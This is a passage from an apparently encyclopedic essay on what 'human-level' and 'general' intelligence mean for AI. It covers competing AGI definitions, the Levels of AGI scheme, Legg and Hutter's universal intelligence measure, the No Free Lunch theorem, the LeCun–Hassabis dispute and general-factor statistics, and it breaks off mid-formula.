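# Comparing AI with animals and humans: what "human-level intelligence" can mean and why the comparisons are disputed

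## What human-level, general and superhuman intelligence mean

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches people across some range of intellectual tasks. Researchers, companies and governments use the phrase to measure progress in AI, and they disagree about whether present systems have reached that level. Most of the debate concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. LLMs are the basis of current chatbots and of agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

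Publications from 2026 disagree about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence, and whether it can. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the first question in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high scores on standard tests for flexibility in the real world. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay from October, goes further and argues that AI with general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems one would have to copy. Others doubt that the question is well posed. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point. *Turing cycles*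 (2026), a response to the *Nature* commentary, answers the commentary's title question with yes in one sense and no in another, arguing that human-level intelligence is a grab bag of abilities.

Some of this is a disagreement about facts. If mathematics cannot model a mind, redefining terms will not make general AI possible. But Chen and colleagues and Marcus are looking at the same systems and much the same test results, and they disagree about what would count as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how much the choice of definition matters by checking one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three others,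 including those based on how efficiently a system learns, and there was too little evidence to judge it under the economic definitions. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the tally deserves little weight, but it is harder to dismiss the finding that the verdict changed with the definition while the evidence stayed the same.

### The basic terms and where they came from

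In most of this literature, intelligence means what a system can do or learn to do. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, and researchers dispute whether it is one capacity or many. Narrow AI does one kind of task, however well. For example, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion but could only play chess.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with intelligence about as broad and capable as a human's, though there is no agreed definition. Human-level AI matches a human reference group on a set of tasks under stated conditions, and a claim that an AI is human-level is incomplete without the group, the tasks and the conditions. The two terms differ, although many writers treat them as synonyms. A chess program that plays like a decent club player, for example, is human-level at chess but not general. The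 philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Even the line between narrow and general AI is unclear. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow. Yet Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already classified it as general, at the lowest level, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023).

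The term AGI is older than any of these systems. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the danger that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Few people noticed the term, and in 2001 the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. (Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers the year as "2002 or so".) The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. "Strong AI" was also in use, but it implied that existing programs were weak,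 and philosophers already used it for something else. Goertzel liked that "general" recalled *g*, the general factor that psychologists find behind scores on many different tests, but acknowledged that the name was imperfect because no real system will ever be totally general.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote the definition from Goertzel's book, which includes a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. Marcus and his co-authors accuse recent writers of weakening an original standard, for instance by equating AGI with economically useful work. But there were at least two original standards, and they differ on the points now in dispute. Gubrud's original definition included usefulness in industry, while Goertzel's book introduced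 self-control and the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems.

The other meaning of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Whether an AI system has experiences is a separate question from what it can do. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine.

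Ability is also not quite the same as output. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could give all the right answers without being intelligent at all. In principle, this objection is hard to answer. Nobody could build the table, which might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin regards that as beside the point. A related, more practical worry about real systems is that they have seen the test questions before. That is one reason Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their questions private.

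### What "human-level" leaves unsaid

Majumdar has a compact way of writing the problem down. The generality of an agent A is

G(A) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

where Π is how well A does on the task τ, B is a budget of resources such as computing power, time and tools, and μ is the mix of tasks, that is, how often each kind turns up. A different μ or B gives a different score for the same agent. And the formula has no people in it yet. To get from "general" to "human-level" one has to pick some people and put them through the same tasks on a comparable budget.

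The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people a system is compared with. The median adult, the educated adult, the expert, the best person alive and humanity taken together set very different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A program that translates Finnish into Korean badly would outperform almost everyone on earth, since hardly anyone can do it at all, but it might still do worse than every working Finnish-to-Korean translator.

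In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with the best chess programs. (Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, has said elsewhere that current AI is less intelligent than a house cat.) There is also no one person who is both a brain surgeon and a master plumber. Requiring AGI to do anything humans can do therefore compares it with the whole species rather than with one person, and no human being has ever met that standard.

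Definitions also differ in which tasks they cover. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, whereas the "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Writers can easily switch from one scope to another without noticing. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out what looks like an example in the *Nature* commentary. Chen and colleagues start from almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, even though their own starting point was also based on humans.

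The conditions of a test can by themselves decide how an AI system compares with people. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. Their rule is that people and machines should get the same instructions, response format and tools. Morris and colleagues would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. Time also matters, since a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is worth more than one that needs six hours. The same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, so it is unfair to compare its best of twenty attempts with a person's only attempt. The comparison should also include cost, because a system may equal an expert's performance but charge ten times the expert's fee.

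The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that general-purpose AI performs at or above the level of human experts on standardised evaluations in a growing range of well-defined subjects. This claim specifies the people (experts) and the tasks (exam-style questions), and partly specifies the conditions, but it does not cover experts' everyday work.

OpenAI's definition is about performing tasks, while the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. On Chollet's view, a system with a thousand excellent skills could still be rather unintelligent if each had taken an enormous amount of practice. Chen and colleagues disagree, giving the example of a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery but plays just as well as one who took a single year. The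 two are equally good at chess, but how long each took to learn it may help predict how they would cope with an unfamiliar game.

A final question is whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. This matters because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The image of jaggedness goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system like that can be very good on average and still awkward to use, because the user cannot tell beforehand which tasks it will do badly.

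People's abilities are uneven too, but according to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), competent adults can notice a weakness and work around it, as when a student who has been putting off work gets a D and starts working harder. The paper calls this self-monitoring metacognition and presumes that a lack of it is part of what makes AI jagged. If that is right, a gap of the same size hurts a machine's performance more than a person's.

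### The Levels of AGI scheme

The best-known attempt to define some of these terms is a scheme that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It classifies AI systems by performance, meaning how well they do compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
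|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold | None |

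A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of skilled adults. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. This settles several questions about what "human-level" means, since the comparison is with skilled adults, learning counts, and physical tasks do not. A system only has to be capable of the work, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by "AGI". Their top level, artificial superintelligence, is in one respect less demanding than Bostrom's superintelligence, since a system could reach it by narrowly beating the best human, whereas Bostrom's requires greatly exceeding human performance.

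Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves much undecided. They do not list the tasks, and they do not settle whether some tasks are compulsory or whether the humans may use tools. They also give no number for "most", though they expect the required share to be very high but probably short of 100%, because individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. The scheme also divides performance into five grades above "No AI" but generality into only two categories, so a system that is competent at half of all cognitive tasks has no obvious place.

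### Two invented systems

Suppose that testers measure two systems on five abilities and express each result as a percentile of adults.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Ability 5 | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99 | 99 | 95 | 60 | 5 | 71.6 | 5 |
| System B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

System A has a much higher average score than System B, but B's lowest score is higher than A's. If human-level means an average above 50, both systems qualify. If it means at least 50 on every ability, only B qualifies.

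Each rule suits a different kind of work. The average makes sense when the work can be divided, so that A does the tasks it is good at and someone else does the rest. The weakest ability matters more in a job that needs all five abilities in turn, where a failure at any step ruins the result. The average also depends on the mix of tasks, Majumdar's μ. With equal weights A is well ahead, but if the fifth ability makes up more than about 40% of the work and the other four share the remainder equally, B scores higher.

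Most adults would fail the stricter rule. Half are above the median on any one ability, but far fewer are above it on all five. If the abilities were unrelated, one adult in 32 would pass. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the share. But even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair (1 would be a perfect correlation) and scores that follow the usual bell curve, only about one in six would pass. Under the same assumptions, one in eleven would pass on the ten mental faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose to test. So a system that beats the median on every ability has done something that most people cannot do, and "as good as a typical person" understates its performance.

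The Levels of AGI scheme rates a system by the standard it reaches on "most" tasks, rather than by its average or weakest ability. Applying it here assumes that the five abilities are the full set of tasks and that the percentiles are percentiles of skilled adults. If "most" means a simple majority, System A is an Expert AGI, because it is above the 90th percentile on three of the five abilities, and System B is Competent. If "most" means nine tasks in ten, B is still Competent, but A drops to Emerging because it reaches the 50th percentile on only four of the five. Morris and colleagues have a very high share in mind, which would favour B.

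## Theoretical arguments over a general intelligence and a single scale

Whether System A or System B ranks higher depends on how much weight each ability gets. A single scale for all minds would need a weight for every possible task. Some theorists have tried to derive the weights from mathematics, so that nobody has to pick them. Others think that any set of weights is arbitrary. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

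### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to derive the weights is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). It condenses definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game, a puzzle or a whole world. At each turn the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but this covers almost every goal because anything can earn reward in some environment. Animal trainers use the same method when they give treats for one behaviour and not for another, and it needs no language.

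The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments e in E, of 2^(−K(e)) × V(π, e)

where

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 (they may involve chance);
- V(π, e) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment e;
- K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of e, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes e on some fixed computer, the reference machine;
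- 2^(−K(e)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives an environment with a 10-bit description a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million, so simple environments count for most of the score. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two turns, climbing earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom.

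Legg and Hutter could not count all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight so that agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, would do well on average. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

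*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity. Under such a weighting, an agent could perform superbly in environments that take a very long program to describe, such as a hospital, and its score would barely rise.

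The measure ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless outside chess, which is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, so it can learn a little almost anywhere. AIXI, an imaginary agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human sense organs.

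In Majumdar's terms, Legg and Hutter use simplicity to set the mix of tasks and deliberately leave out the budget. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They also accept the consequence that bothers Maudlin, which is that a gigantic look-up table would be intelligent by their measure if it performed well in enough environments.

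No program can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a test. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating environments at random and trying the agent in each. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which is older and related, replaces K with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time. A typical question is which letter follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People have taken the test, with plausible results, but it consists only of continuing sequences or filling gaps in them, and involves no environment to act in. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a test for agents that do act, and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward.

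### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. For example, chess can be written in one word in a programming language that has a built-in command for it.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and an auction, and two agents, P and Q. On one reference machine, the maze has a complexity of 1 and the auction 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another, the complexities are reversed.

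| | Expected reward in the maze | Expected reward in the auction | Score with maze 1, auction 3 | Score with maze 3, auction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.200 |
| Agent Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.488 |

P's first score, for example, is 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.425. P is more intelligent on one machine and Q on the other, although neither agent has changed.

The invariance theorem offers a partial defence against this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. A fixed number of extra bits is harmless for many purposes, but here each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. A translator of only ten bits in each direction lets that weight rise or fall by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change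 of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores almost zero on a suitably chosen reference machine. They construct an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it takes any other. They then choose a machine on which this environment is so simple that it receives, say, 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded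 that the measure is entirely subjective.

A badly chosen reference machine can impair an agent as well as a measurement. AIXI needs its own reference machine to judge which environments are likely, and Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI almost certain that leaving some fixed routine means zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI never leaves it and so never gets evidence that this prediction is wrong. Programs that only predict do not have this problem, because they see the right answer whatever they guess. For them, changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that no such guarantee can exist for AIXI.

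These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a good way to exclude them by requiring a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily machines imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Some bad machines also need only a short translator to imitate an ordinary one. About ten extra bits are enough for a machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, though translation in the other direction needs a longer program.

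Leike and Hutter did not show that switching between the simple reference machines a computer scientist would choose changes the ranking of any two agents people care about. Legg and Hutter hoped that such machines would mostly give the same rankings, which may be right but is unproven. For now, universal intelligence is a separate scale for each reference machine, and mathematics alone does not settle which machine to use.

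### The No Free Lunch theorem

Legg and Hutter weighted environments unequally, and the No Free Lunch theorem explains why some such choice is unavoidable. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997. In the version for learning, which Majumdar uses, all learning methods have the same expected error, averaged over all possible problems with each counting equally. (The errors are those on cases that the learner has not seen yet.)

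If all strings of 0s and 1s are equally likely, no method of predicting the next digit beats any other on average. For example, a learner that sees 0, 1, 0, 1 has to choose between two possible strings, 01010 and 01011. Because both are equally likely, a learner that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is a learner that always breaks it. The same holds for every other opening.

The theorem rules out a learner that is better than the rest without any assumptions about the problems it will face, but it allows one that is better across a huge range of problems with some regularity in them. Almost all of the problems the theorem weights equally are noise with nothing to learn, while the problems people care about have plenty of regularity. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence because they do not weight environments equally.

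A more general agent can still do worse than a specialized one in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it. Google's driving software, for example, would drive more safely than AIXI but do worse at anything unrelated to driving.

Majumdar starts from this dependence on the mix of tasks and defines AGI by nine requirements, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks and robustness. Whether a system meets them depends on the stated mix of tasks and the stated budget. The main theorem is that one system can be an AGI under one mix and not under another. Majumdar proves this by taking one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and making each in turn the whole mix. The proof is correct but rather trivial, since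 nobody would propose either mix. Still, it shows that calling a system an AGI without stating the mix is as incomplete as calling it human-level.

Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy it, but the theorem behind this is weaker than the claim. If the breadth requirement lets a system fail on 5% of the mix, the theorem shows that the system no longer qualifies once more than 5% of the mix is moved onto a task it fails. A smaller shift disqualifies only a system that was already close to the limit. For example, if a system was failing on 1% of the mix, a shift of 2% can raise its failures to 3% at most, and it still qualifies.

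Majumdar also shows that no program can certify AGI without error, so an AI cannot reliably certify itself as AGI. The result relies on a classic theorem of computer science that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every other program. Evaluators can still get a good estimate by testing a particular system on a particular mix of tasks, as they do in practice.

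### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

These distinctions came up in a public quarrel in December 2025. On a podcast, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. LeCun gave the example of chess, which humans play terribly because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves. LeCun had taken the same position in an earlier lecture, described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, saying that our intelligence seems general to us because we can only consider the problems we can imagine.

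Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that humans could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

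The appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it looks, because a laptop is also approximately a Turing machine and nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason. Hassabis adds that the system must be able to learn, which a bare laptop does not do. But with unlimited time, even learning might not take much intelligence, since, as Legg and Hutter observed, a system might eventually succeed just by trying a vast number of possible solutions. The remark about science and aeroplanes is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory.

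Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered Hassabis in February 2026. They deny that they confused the two ideas, because in their view humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn any computable task. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they do not think is obvious, they argue that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The number of possible problems is enormous even for a grid of nine black or white squares, which has 512 possible patterns and 2^512 ways of sorting them into two groups, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But almost all of these ways are arbitrary lists with no rule behind them. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no learner has an advantage on such lists, so failing at them is a weak reason to call humans specialised.

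Their chess example is more persuasive. Writing a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen is no longer especially difficult, so Carlsen's level of play is not hard to reach by a computational standard. Humans just happen to be bad at chess. Conversely, walking is easy for people and hard for computers, a pattern AI researchers call Moravec's paradox. Human ancestors were under selection for walking for a very long time, and never for chess. Human ability therefore does follow the history of the species, and how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how hard it is in general.

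Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "general". Hassabis agrees that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn a very wide range of things. LeCun reserves "general" for something close to all possible tasks, while Hassabis uses it for a very wide range that one kind of brain can learn. The claim that humans are general is therefore false in LeCun's sense but may well be true in Hassabis's.

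Some of the disagreement is factual, though, including whether a specialist beats a generalist with the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues think it does, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structure by concentrating on that one problem, and to cases where training a model on several tasks makes it worse at each. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but they concede that training on related tasks can help. They also accept that a generalist might match a specialist by developing specialised parts, though it would still be a single system doing both jobs.

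LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about large language models. LeCun argues that an LLM produces its answer piece by piece and that the errors build up. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that an answer of n steps is entirely correct is (1 − e)^n, so a 1% error rate leaves a 100-step answer correct only 37% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. A system that checks its own work could do better, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Neither man seems to have changed his view much since. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, from May 2026, reports that LeCun still maintains that current AI is not intelligent at all.

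### A proposed replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI. They say a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, meaning that people can measure progress towards the goal, and they argue that the popular definitions fail these tests. *A Definition of AGI* is inconsistent because it uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and humans are not general. Chollet's definition by learning efficiency is also inconsistent, since Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Universal intelligence and the Levels of AGI scheme are not feasible, because no finite system can do well at so many tasks. OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", is not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

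Some of these criticisms are harsh. The charge of inconsistency is about the word "general" and would disappear if the definitions used "broad" instead, though Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters a great deal when it names the goal of an entire field. Universal intelligence also doesn't require strong performance everywhere. It gives every agent a score, and the scale isn't infeasible just because no agent can reach the top.

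Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. This differs from OpenAI's definition by focusing on what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. But SAI also has the weighting problem, because combining learning speeds across tasks requires deciding how much a week saved in learning surgery counts relative to a week saved in learning chess. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possibilities. It is therefore doubtful whether SAI passes their own test of being assessable. SAI also sets a higher bar than matching a well-educated adult, since it requires exceeding humans at any task they can do.

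### Strange intelligence and savant systems

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the idea of general intelligence but reject a single scale for it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They object to adding up abilities across that range into a single total. They also reject the picture of AI climbing a line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence, which people who predict an "intelligence explosion" also tend to assume.

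Some critics call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it once machines meet it, as happened with chess. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, recently said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. Revising the standard can be justified, however. People once took skill at chess to be a sign of broad intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it was not.

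"Human-level" is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone listing all kinds of tasks, weighting each one and calculating that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another model, about as plausible, would give a very different number. The standard is also arguably unprincipled because it favours what one species happens to be good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why humans rather than apes should be the standard. Humans learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They would also do badly if judged by what dolphins can do in the sea.

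If a single capacity that was real and measurable underlay all these abilities, one could measure it instead of deciding how to weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes much intelligent processing, but they see no reason to think that it draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. The question is partly empirical, because psychologists do find a general factor in human test scores, but a factor that links abilities in people need not link them in machines.

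Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the single scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and AI is stranger than either because it has no evolutionary history or bodily needs. One should therefore expect AI to combine superhuman performance with mistakes that hardly any human would make.

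Image-recognition programs are their main example. Researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics, including Marcus, have taken this as proof that the programs never grasped the concept. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody cites as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither a single bizarre failure nor a single excellent result, such as a high IQ score, settles whether a system has general intelligence. That seems right for isolated failures, but it should not be extended to failures that keep recurring in important work, because a self-driving car that misses altered stop signs is dangerous however reasonable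 its methods are.

Their argument builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than humans in some areas and well below them in others. The idea is close to that of a jagged profile, but Schneider draws a conclusion about the future from it. On the usual view, AGI means behaving like a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. Today's chatbots already exceed people in several ways, so developers would have to make them worse at some things to hit that mark. Anyone who waits for AI to become humanlike before expecting superintelligence may therefore get no warning. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel have reservations about the word "savant", which comes from a label that many autistic people find objectionable.)

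Schneider's warning is compatible with a single scale of intelligence. A system that rises from below human level to above it must pass human level at some point, but its mix of abilities there can be very unlike a human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who compare the scale to a mountain, go further and deny that it has a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

### Comparisons that need no weights

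Their argument shows that no scale is uniquely correct, but some rankings hold on every reference machine. A third agent, R, expects a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.5 in the auction. R equals P in the maze and beats it in the auction, so R scores higher than P on both reference machines (0.463 against 0.425, and 0.350 against 0.200), and would on any other. When one system is at least as good as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher whatever the weights. The order of R and Q, however, still reverses when the complexities of the two tasks are swapped.

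One system can be ranked above another without weighting the tasks if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, but this requires a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some. Whenever two agents act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads to that situation and then gives reward forever after one agent's choice and none after the other's. Somebody therefore has to choose the list, but a list is easier to agree on than a set of weights, because people who disagree about how much chess matters can all accept that it belongs on the list. Removing tasks from the list cannot put the weaker system ahead, although adding new ones can.

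Even a clearly better system will rarely win every task on a long list. If it has a 95% chance of beating its rival on each of 100 unrelated tasks, its chance of winning all 100 is about 0.6%. It is more practical to ask which weights would reverse the ranking. System A has the higher average unless its weak fifth ability makes up more than about 40% of the work, and people who can't agree on the exact share may still agree that it is below 40%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use similar reasoning when they grant that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

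A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would rank above humans under nearly any weighting of the domains of interest, so the concept makes sense without a single scale. "Human-level" is more problematic. If a system is better than humans in some domains and worse in others, whether it has reached human level overall depends on how the domains are weighted.

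## Statistical evidence for a general factor in people, animals and AI

If a single capacity lay behind all mental abilities, nobody would need to choose how much weight to give each one. Psychologists have looked for such a capacity since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call this statistical pattern the general factor, or *g*. Researchers have since found similar patterns in mice, dogs and language models.

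### How to compute a general factor

The calculation starts from the scores of many subjects on several tests. Researchers compute a correlation for each pair of tests. It is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall perfectly together. Here is an invented example with three tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
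| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Puzzles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The next step is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one subject to the next. Each test is first rescaled to a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the scores spread), so the total variance is 3. The three tests get equal weights because they correlate equally. The plain sum of their scores has a variance of 6.6, the total of the nine numbers in the table. Bigger weights would inflate that figure, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1, which means dividing the variance by 3. The first component has a variance of 2.2, or 73% of the total.

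For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

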